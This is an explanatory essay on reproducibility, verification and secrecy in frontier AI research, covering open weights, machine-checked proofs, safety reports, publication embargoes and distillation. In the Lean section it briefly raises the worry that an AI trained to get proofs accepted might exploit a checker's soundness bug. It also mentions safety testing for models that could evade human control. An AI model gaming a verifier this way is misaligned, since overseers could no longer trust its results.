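1. Science needs results that other people can reproduce.
2. Closed models prevent people from reproducing results.
3. Therefore developers should publish frontier AI research, including the models.

Most scientists would accept the first premise, but how far it holds depends on the kind of check. A general claim about language models should hold up when tested on other models, and a claim that fails there is not much use even if everyone can rerun the original experiment. Reruns are mostly useful for catching errors and explaining disagreements, as in the prime-number dispute. Rebuilding the model matters when the claim is about training. Readers of a verified proof need none of these checks on the model. So the premise supports access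 to whatever a particular claim depends on, which can mean full access or none.

The second premise is true of rebuilding, since nobody can rebuild a model from a secret recipe. It is true of reruns once a company withdraws the model, and uncertain before then. It is false of confirmation by other means, because someone who doubts a finding about GPT-4 can look for the same pattern in an open-weight model.

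Missing code and data can be a bigger obstacle to rerunning a study than a closed model. Angermeir and colleagues began with 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, but only 18 appeared to come with complete code and data, and 13 of those turned out to lack something needed for a rerun. The team ran the remaining five studies repeatedly and checked whether the published figures fell within the range where 95% of the new results should lie. It could not fully reproduce any of them, though two seemed partly reproducible.

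Missing or unusable materials therefore eliminated 64 of the 69 studies, and the researchers could have published most of those materials themselves. Open weights would not have supplied the missing code. The five failures are better evidence against closed models, but five is a small number, and the team could not always tell whether a changed model or something else caused a failure.

Even if both premises were entirely true, the conclusion would follow only if the gain to science from reproducibility outweighed the drawbacks of publication, including lost revenue and possible misuse. There are also practical objections about how much openness would improve reproducibility.

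### Open weights without the recipe

Most open-weight models come without the data and code needed to rebuild them, a limitation that supporters of open weights acknowledge. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list scientific reproducibility among the benefits of open weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, but note that it does not extend to training. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

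James Landay, who directs Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls open weights "open distribution" and argues that outsiders need the training data before they can test, reproduce or challenge a developer's work, according to HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). This is too sweeping, because people can test an open-weight model in many ways without its data. But he is right that researchers need the data for some questions, such as how the training text shaped a model's cultural assumptions.

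Secret training data can also make the score on an ordinary exam misleading. If the data included the exam questions, the model may have scored well only because it memorized the answers. A rerun would give the same high score and not reveal the problem, but someone with the data could search it for the questions. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use, where possible, models with open data, training code and checkpoints, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM.

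### The cost of rebuilding a model

A complete recipe is useful only to people who can afford to follow it. Google's larger transformer of 2017 took only 672 chip-hours to train, but modern models take far more. A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations in training is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

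Motif 3 was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, which requires about 7.5 × 10²² calculations for every billion parameters the model uses per token. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training takes about 52,000 chip-hours and costs roughly $100,000 per billion parameters. A model that used 30 billion parameters per token would need about 1.6 million chip-hours and $3 million. The chip speed, price and model size are illustrative, not Motif's own figures, and the estimate leaves out failed runs, staff and data preparation.

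A careful test would take more than one rebuild, because training runs with different random starting values produce somewhat different models. To credit an improvement to a new filter, a team would ideally train several models with the filter and several without it. At $3 million each, six models would cost $18 million.

This seriously limits rebuilding, but an open recipe is still useful. The developers of Motif 3 took most of their training text from Nvidia's open datasets and used it to build a new model. Researchers can also try a recipe at a smaller scale. By the same rule of thumb, a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the text takes a hundredth of the computation to train. However, some abilities and faults appear only in large models, so a small rebuild can support a claim about a large model but can't settle it.

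Lack of compute is a much smaller obstacle to reruns. Kimi K3 is too big for most laboratories to run, but several companies sell access to open-weight models they host, and a researcher who distrusts one host can use another. Michaelov and colleagues also mention publicly supported services in the United States and Europe that let researchers examine the internal workings of widely used open-weight models for free.

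### Why exact reruns can fail

Two people can run the same weights on the same question and get different answers. One reason is that most services deliberately choose each token partly at random to make the text more varied. Users can often reduce this randomness, but they can't always eliminate it.

Another reason is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, and then adds 100, it gets 100.8 and rounds this to 101. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders. The discrepancies are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a discrepancy can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards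 may differ. Some operators also store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, a practice called quantization, which causes larger discrepancies.

This objection applies only if reproducing a result requires identical text. The Association for Computing Machinery asks for agreement "with stated precision", and other sciences also work with measurements that vary. A researcher can run a test many times, report the range of results, and see whether someone else's results fall within it, much as Angermeir and colleagues did. Open weights also help, because researchers can record the chips and software they used and publish their code. Users of a closed model rarely know which chips or software produced their answers.

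### Findings about the closed frontier

Some questions are about the strongest models or the most popular products, and most of those models and products are closed. If a hospital wants to know whether the chatbot its patients use gives dangerous advice, it cannot learn this from a study of OLMo. A rule that scientists may use only open models would keep them from studying the systems that affect the public most.

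As a partial answer, Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever the research allows it. They accept studies of closed products when the product is the subject. But they reject the common practice of choosing a closed model for other research because it has the highest reported scores, since those scores come from comparisons that closed models cannot reliably support. For many medical tasks, using an open-weight model may sacrifice little performance. Wolfrath and colleagues cite studies in which such models performed competitively at summarising medical evidence and extracting findings from radiology reports. They also recommend that researchers archive the weights alongside the paper when a result must stay reproducible for a long time.

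Following that advice would change which models scientists use but require nothing of the companies at the frontier. Those companies could still remove much of the difficulty without publishing their newest work, by keeping old snapshots available to researchers for years or releasing a model's weights when they withdraw it from sale. OpenAI withdrew the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 three years after launching it, when publishing the weights would have given away much less than in 2023. Releasing them would let people rerun old experiments, including the one on prime numbers, but would not let them rebuild GPT-4. It also would not help anyone check a claim about a model that came out last week.

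## Claims that only the developer can check

Some of the boldest claims about AI concern models that nobody outside the company that developed them has used. Outsiders can check a proof or program that such a model produced. But if the company says that the model worked without human help, that it rarely fails, or that it refuses to assist criminals, the only evidence may be the company's own records. In autumn 2026, mathematicians could check the hundreds of proofs they received, but not the accompanying claims about the models that produced them.

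### How a computer checks a proof

Many of these proofs came as code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI writes a statement in Lean and then proves it in small steps. A short program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A formal proof involves so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

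The kernel cannot tell whether the statement is the one people care about. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n\quad\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c,n \text{ with } n\geq 3$$

Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made a famous problem easier would be worse, because someone could then give a valid proof without solving the real problem.

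Buzzard recommends four tests for Lean code, especially when an AI wrote it:

1. The statement in the code means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors.
3. The code proves that exact statement.
4. The proof is valid according to the kernel and, ideally, other checkers too.

The last test needs more than one checker because Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could make it accept a false proof. Some people worry that an AI trained to get its proofs accepted might find another.

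### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. It grouped them into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the release also included Lean code for many of the proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, an estimate of the average compute and statistics on how many problems the model had tried.

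Outsiders found mistakes almost immediately. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof at that point.

Even that percentage needs care, because Buzzard counted 290 results with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything. Buzzard had no reason to think the remaining results would fail his tests, but by mid-November nobody had run them systematically.

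All of this work could go ahead without the model, but outsiders need the model to check claims about how it got its results. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A correct proof looks the same whether the model wrote it in one attempt or a team of specialists guided it for a month. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat such claims "as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

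OpenAI acknowledged some exceptions to its usual procedure, including a result on the Riemann zeta function whose write-up people edited for readability, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study. The panel asks AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the compute behind each result. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that OpenAI set up this panel to advise it and other companies. OpenAI followed the advice in part. It withheld the prompts and the compute for individual problems, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that it did not name the model.

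The number of attempts matters because a success means less if it came after many failures. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, it gave their cost but not the number of problems on which the model had failed, as Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out. In October it disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro. These figures allow a rough estimate. If N is the number of problems, S the number of successes, and c_s and c_f the average compute for a success and a failure, then

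$$\text{compute per success}=c_s+\frac{N-S}{S}\,c_f$$

If each of the 372 families answers one problem and a failure takes as long as a success, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems, and each success took about 32 hours of compute, counting the failures. Both assumptions may be wrong. OpenAI published only results that it considered significant, so the model may have solved other problems, and the company has not said how long the model worked on unsolved problems. The three-hour figure is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a university would need to get a result of this kind.

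### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones called trivial zeros, have real part one half:

$$\zeta(s)=0 \text{ and } 0<\text{Re}(s)<1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

One of OpenAI's October manuscripts makes a weaker claim, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he released about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Alpöge had a written version, drafted with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages.

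Volunteers checked the code within a day. On 21 November Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) carried a joint statement from the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, expressing "full confidence" in the proof. They applied Buzzard's four tests:

- The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it before anyone had a proof.
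- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

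The accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The joint statement lists it among the checkers that had accepted the proof, while Maier wrote that the default kernel's run over the whole export was still going on the morning of 22 November. By then Lean's own checker had accepted every file separately, and no check had rejected anything. An error now seems very unlikely. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). But its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing doesn't indicate doubt about the proof.

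Outsiders know much less about how Alpöge and Claude found it. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that the announcement did not say which version of Claude Alpöge used, so readers cannot tell whether it was a model that Anthropic sells or an internal one. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, relaying the Washington Post, reported that it was also unclear how much compute they used and how they divided the work. Alpöge wrote that he had steered Claude towards a promising idea and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz gave Alpöge more credit, comparing the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

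| | OpenAI's manuscripts | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | About 42% of main results in October | Yes, with several independent checkers |
| Model | Unnamed and unreleased | Claude, version not stated |
| Compute | An average per result | Not known |
| Human role | One prompt for nearly every paper, by OpenAI's account | Alpöge steered; the division of labour is unclear |

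A checked proof also does not give anyone an understanding of the mathematics. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, and Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. A rival proof appeared on the same day. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician, had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, found the draft credible, but mathematicians must read its 900 pages to find out whether it is right.

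How much help Claude had affects more than who gets credit, because people use the proof as evidence of what AI can do. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who called this theorem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The newsletter also raises the possibility that such ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Someone deciding between these views would want to know how often Claude fails, how much it relied on an expert and how it performs on other work, none of which is in the 17 million lines of code.

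Anthropic's August result on the zeros of the zeta function raises the same difficulty. According to Scientific American, the company says its staff did little more than encourage Claude, which tried 650 ideas that failed and directed 60 subordinate copies of itself. Anthropic reports that the Lean version of the proof passes a standard validation tool, but that tool tests the theorem and can't show how much the staff contributed.

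A proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on it with Alpöge, said OpenAI had taken the same route as they had. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further allegations that OpenAI used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools. OpenAI strongly denies wrongdoing. To settle this dispute, an investigator would need the company's logs and training records.

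### Research figures and safety reports

Companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI performs. Such a figure depends heavily on what the company counts. Suppose a project takes a researcher eight hours to plan and an AI two hours to program, and the AI writes 950 of the 1,000 lines of code. The AI did 95% of the work by lines and 20% by hours. If the researcher had the idea that made the project succeed, neither percentage describes the AI's contribution well. To recalculate the figure, an outsider would need the company's code, staff records and rules for deciding who did what. Whether customers find the company's AI useful would not confirm or refute the figure.

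Safety claims are also hard for outsiders to check. Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests whether it could help with serious crimes or evade human control, then summarises the results in a model card or system card. Readers can run some of these tests once the model is on sale, but not on an earlier version without safeguards, where tests often reveal the most. They also cannot examine models that the company uses only internally, which can be dangerous too.

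A promise to report such tests may guarantee little, as Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. In 2023 and 2024, Google and other companies made voluntary commitments to governments to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, describing the release as experimental, and published the card about three weeks later. TechCrunch reported that experts found the card sparse and that it did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for identifying dangerous capabilities. Google later published more information. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments.

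Labeling the model "experimental" does not justify the delay, because the public could already use it, and a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model. For three weeks, the public had to take Google's word that it had done the safety tests, though the delay does not show that Google had skipped them or that the model was unsafe.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

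Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much companies disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company one point for each of 100 items of information that it makes public. The items cover what went into the company's main model (such as data, labour and compute), the model itself (such as its abilities and risks) and what happens after release (such as who uses it). For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched public documents. They later asked companies to submit reports, which led some to disclose information they had not published before.

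| Edition | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

By the 2025 edition, most of the earlier improvement had disappeared. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, compute and the effects of their models after release. The researchers had revised the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which may explain some of the fall. The averages are therefore a rough guide to the trend.

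The index measures disclosure, which is only a first step toward verification. A company can earn the point for publishing its training compute even if no outsider can confirm the number.

### What journals have asked for

A scientific journal has some power to demand evidence, because companies want the prestige of publishing in it. In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they interact with. The journal normally expects researchers to share their code, but DeepMind provided only a description of the algorithm and a website where scientists could make a limited number of predictions a day. Roland Dunbrack, one of the reviewers, said he had asked for the code and not received it.

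More than a thousand scientists signed a letter protesting that without the code nobody could properly test the paper's claims or build on them. *Nature*'s editors defended the exception in an editorial, arguing that private companies pay for most of the world's research and development, much of which never appears in a journal, and that it was important to bring such work into peer review. This is a reasonable argument for some flexibility, but peer review loses much of its value if the reviewers cannot examine what they are reviewing. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so in November 2024, for non-commercial use. It gave the weights only to academics who applied for them.

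DeepSeek's R1 was easier to check because its weights were already public when *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, so reviewers and everyone else could test the model. Eight experts reviewed the paper, and DeepSeek responded by adding information about the model's training data and safety. It also disclosed that training R1 from its existing base model had cost about $294,000, a figure that excludes the much larger cost of the base model.

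The reviewers still had to take DeepSeek's word for some of its claims. OpenAI had suggested that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but said that the web pages used to train its base model might include text generated by those models. DeepSeek did not publish the data, so the reviewers could not search it. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, found the denial plausible because other teams' experiments with similar methods had produced good results. Such experiments can show that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's outputs, but not whether it used them.

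### Who decides what evaluators publish

Few companies submit their models to a journal, and journal reviewers rarely get to test a model before its release. Some developers let outside evaluators run such tests under contract. These evaluators can see evidence that the public never sees, but readers still depend on the developer if it controls the evaluators' report.

In October 2026 Reuters reported a dispute over whether Anthropic and OpenAI may approve or redact what outside evaluators publish about their models. Researchers called for the evaluators' independence in an open letter. A developer can have good reasons to want to read a report before it is published. The report might contain a working method for defeating the model's safeguards, a customer's data or technical details that would help a competitor. It might also contain mistakes the developer could correct.

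None of these grounds requires letting the company reject the findings. Suppose an evaluator writes ten accurate reports and the company blocks the three that would embarrass it most. The seven published reports are true, but a reader who sees only those will think too well of the company's models, and cannot correct for this without knowing that the other three exist. A contract could let the company remove specified kinds of dangerous or confidential detail while leaving the evaluator free to publish its conclusions and say how much the company removed.

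## The commercial case for keeping research secret

Companies that withhold details of their models often say they are protecting themselves from competitors. Economists have argued that some secrecy benefits everyone, because companies would do less research if they could keep none of it to themselves.

### The argument from incentives

The argument has three premises:

1. A research result costs a lot to find and very little to copy.
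2. A company pays for research only if it expects to keep enough of the gain to cover the cost.
3. If it publishes a result at once, competitors can use the result for free, and the company keeps less of the gain.
4. Therefore companies do more research when they can keep some of it secret.

When an innovation benefits people other than its inventor, economists call those gains spillovers. The San Francisco Fed (1998) describes them as improvements that reach other firms, which can "free-ride" on the discovery. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Why the Private Sector Underinvests in Innovation* reports that studies have found the original inventor gets only a third to a half of an innovation's economic benefits.

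Richard Nelson applied this reasoning to basic research in 1959. He pointed out that a basic finding is often most useful as a starting point for other research, much of it in fields where the company that paid for the finding sells nothing. A company with many different products has a better chance of using an unexpected result, so it has more reason to pay for basic research.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, extended the analysis to information in general. Once somebody has discovered something, society gains most if everyone can use it for free, but then nobody earns anything by discovering it. Information is also hard to sell, because a buyer can't tell what it is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it without paying. Any buyer can also pass it on. Patents help only partly, because nobody can trace every use of an idea. This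 seems especially true of AI training methods, since a competitor could use a better way of filtering data without anyone outside noticing.

Neither Arrow nor Nelson concluded that companies should keep research secret. Arrow thought that secrecy would make other people's research less efficient, and that governments or other bodies that don't depend on profit should finance invention. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson still believed that private control of basic findings slows progress, which needs "many minds and competing ideas". The case for secrecy is therefore a case for a second-best arrangement, but it matters because private companies pay for most frontier AI research.

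### A worked example

Suppose a new training method costs $100 million to find, and each month in which only one company can use it is worth $10 million to that company. In millions of dollars, its profit is

$$\text{profit}=10m+B-100$$

where m is the number of months of exclusive use and B is the value of whatever publication brings back. If B is zero, the company loses $100 million by publishing at once and $40 million by publishing after six months. It needs ten months to break even.

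But publication usually benefits the company too. It helps with recruitment, because many scientists want others to read their work. In *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) analyse the conflict between employees with a "taste for science" and firms that worry about competitors. Outsiders may also improve a published method, or build tools around it that make it a standard and work with the company's own products.

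Suppose these benefits are worth $50 million if the company publishes at once and $45 million if it waits six months. Suppose also that competitors would discover the method themselves after eight months.

| Choice | Months of exclusive use | Value of exclusive use | Value of publication | Profit after the $100 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0 | $0 | $50 million | −$50 million |
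| Publish after six months | 6 | $60 million | $45 million | $5 million |
| Never publish | 8 | $80 million | $0 | −$20 million |

Only the embargo is profitable. Permanent secrecy loses money because it forfeits the benefits of publication and gains only two more months.

The example also shows why a company may want more secrecy than the argument supports. If the benefits of publication decline steadily, the research pays for itself after about five and a half months. But the company would earn about $23 million by waiting almost eight months, so it has no commercial reason to publish earlier. The extra delay increases its profit but is not needed to make the research worthwhile.

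### Google's and DeepMind's publication rules

Google's researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, but in February 2023 Jeff Dean, the company's longtime head of AI, told his staff to hold off sharing their work, according to Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, an extract from a Washington Post report. The new rule let researchers publish only after Google had had the chance to use their findings in its products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* attributes the change partly to concern that Google's own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

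Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, later adopted its own stricter publication rules. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts an April 2025 Financial Times report that drew on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to the report, "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

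According to the technology blogger Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that telling researchers early what they could publish saved them wasted effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. This answers a charge of general secrecy but not the complaint about which papers it held back, because a laboratory could publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that competitors would find most useful.

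The incentive argument supports an embargo on those papers, but not another practice that former staff described. Three of them said DeepMind was also reluctant to publish work that made Gemini, Google's main AI model, look worse than other models. Learning that Gemini does badly on a test does not give a competitor an expensive method for free. Google may lose customers, but they leave because they have learned something true about the product. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so the policy did not only protect Google's reputation.

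These are anonymous accounts from 2025, when Demis Hassabis still ran DeepMind day to day. In August 2026 he handed daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Google's chief executive. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the change shifted power back towards Google's headquarters, so there is little reason to expect DeepMind to take a more academic attitude to publication.

### Why companies invested while publishing

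The history of AI seems to contradict the incentive argument, because Google spent heavily on research and made the results public. In 2004 two of its engineers published the design of MapReduce, a system for spreading a calculation over thousands of computers. A writer in the London Review of Books (2025) finds this astonishing, given how central the problem MapReduce solved was to Google's business. DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures in Sifted, a publication about European start-ups.

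But Google earned its money from advertising alongside its search engine, not from selling these ideas. Nobody could copy the search engine from a paper, and better AI improved it. Google also had a head start, since its engineers built MapReduce before they described it. In the terms of the example, Google had some months of exclusive use even when it published freely, and B was large.

The history shows that companies will do research even when they can't keep it secret, but they may do less of some kinds without secrecy. This is most plausible where a company sells the model itself and a paper would help a competitor sell a similar one. Google was in that position after ChatGPT appeared, and it changed its publication rules within three months.

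### Why companies give models away

Some companies profit from openness because they sell complements to AI models, which are products people use together with them. When a product becomes cheaper, people usually want more of its complements, as cheap printers increase the demand for ink. If a business has $1 million to spend on AI and pays $600,000 for access to a closed model, it has $400,000 left for everything else. With free weights, it can spend the whole amount on chips, electricity and staff.

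Nvidia sells the chips, and Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that many small developers need them everywhere, while a few closed laboratories need them in only a few places. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi (2026) adds that small developers are not strong enough to design their own chips, which also benefits Nvidia. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks self-interest has distorted the debate on all sides.

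Chinese developers have similar reasons. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a business that downloads its free Qwen model may rent Alibaba's computers to run it. Moonshot sells its own service and charges large companies that resell Kimi K3. Artzi suspects that state support also partly explains the Chinese releases, but says outsiders can only guess how much, because the system isn't transparent.

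Customers pay less to use open-weight models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found prices 70–90% lower than for closed models of equal ability. But someone still has to pay for training. Artzi points out that volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, whereas training a model requires expensive hardware and energy. A chip company or a government can cover that cost if it benefits in another way, but a company whose only product is the model will find it much harder.

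Meta has changed its mind several times about whether to release its models openly. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers and officials. Somebody leaked them a week later, and Meta tried to have the copies removed. In July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. The Hindustan Times editorial explains that this made commercial sense because free models undercut Meta's closed rivals without hurting its advertising business. In April 2026, as Axios reported, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model in a new series, and kept it closed. Then on 10 August it released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models.

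Meta was an advertising company throughout, so the complements argument cannot explain every change in its policy. A company's position in the race probably matters too. A company whose model trails the best loses little by giving it away and takes customers from the leaders, but a company that hopes to lead has more to lose. Meta can also keep one model closed and publish another, as Google does with its closed Gemini and open-weight Gemma models.

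### Distillation

Even a company that keeps its weights and methods secret has to show customers what its model can do. Arrow observed in 1962 that using information productively "is bound to reveal it, at least in part". Each answer from a language model reveals a little about the model, and a competitor can train its own model on millions of these answers, a technique called distillation.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model:

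| Company | Exchanges alleged | Some of the abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning; grading other answers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would make good training material. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

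Distillation worries closed developers because collecting a model's answers costs a tiny fraction of what it takes to develop a frontier model. Assuming, for illustration, 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, all 16 million answers would cost about $480,000, though long programming tasks would cost more. In the earlier example, if distillation cut exclusive use from six months to three, the $5 million profit would become a $25 million loss.

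A competitor that distills a model, though, learns how it answers but not how its developer trained it, and still needs a capable model of its own to train on the answers. Keeping methods secret therefore still has some value even when competitors can train on the outputs.

The first dispute is over whether the alleged distillation happened. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI has made similar claims about DeepSeek to a US House committee. But the main evidence is in the accusers' own logs. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) reports that the US government accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and that Moonshot denied it. Artzi notes that some people doubt the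 recent accusations because of their timing and the limits of distillation, while others have found evidence for them.

It is even harder to establish how much distillation helped. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. The number of exchanges is not enough to prove this. DeepSeek's share was less than 1% of the total, and if each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, its share would come to 300 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the trillions in a model's main training data. But a small set of well-chosen examples can make a large difference in fine-tuning. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers.

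People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to the fake accounts and the copying of a competitor's product. OpenAI and Google both signed Microsoft's July letter defending open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories defend distillation as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology, but not "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". They want those addressed through specific laws and contracts, not broad restrictions on the technique.

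Anthropic did not sign the letter, but its position is closer to the letter's than that suggests. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Both sides accept ordinary distillation and object to unlawful extraction. They have not agreed on how to distinguish the two, for example when a paying customer with a genuine account breaks the terms of service.

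Many commentators thought Anthropic was in no position to complain. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off, using its AI tools*, recalls that the company had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The comparison is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it does not justify the fake accounts. The incentive argument applies to authors too, because a book takes far more work to write than to copy. A company that uses this argument to protect its model's answers should accept it when other people use it to protect their work.

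If closed developers cannot stop competitors from training on their models' answers, a practice called distillation, they have a reason to sell their best models later or only to customers they trust. Weak protection for models on sale could therefore lead to more secrecy.

### The cost of duplicated research

Secrecy also wastes money when several companies pay to discover the same thing. If five companies each spend $100 million to find the method in the example, together they spend $500 million on a method that one of them could have shared. They also repeat one another's failures, which companies have even less reason to publish than successes.

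Some of this work is useful. Arrow favoured trying many approaches at the start of a project, when nobody knows which will succeed, and five independent teams may find five different methods. But he thought researchers should then choose each next step using everything anyone had learned, which they cannot do if each company hides its results. The chief executive of the start-up Iris.ai similarly warned that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

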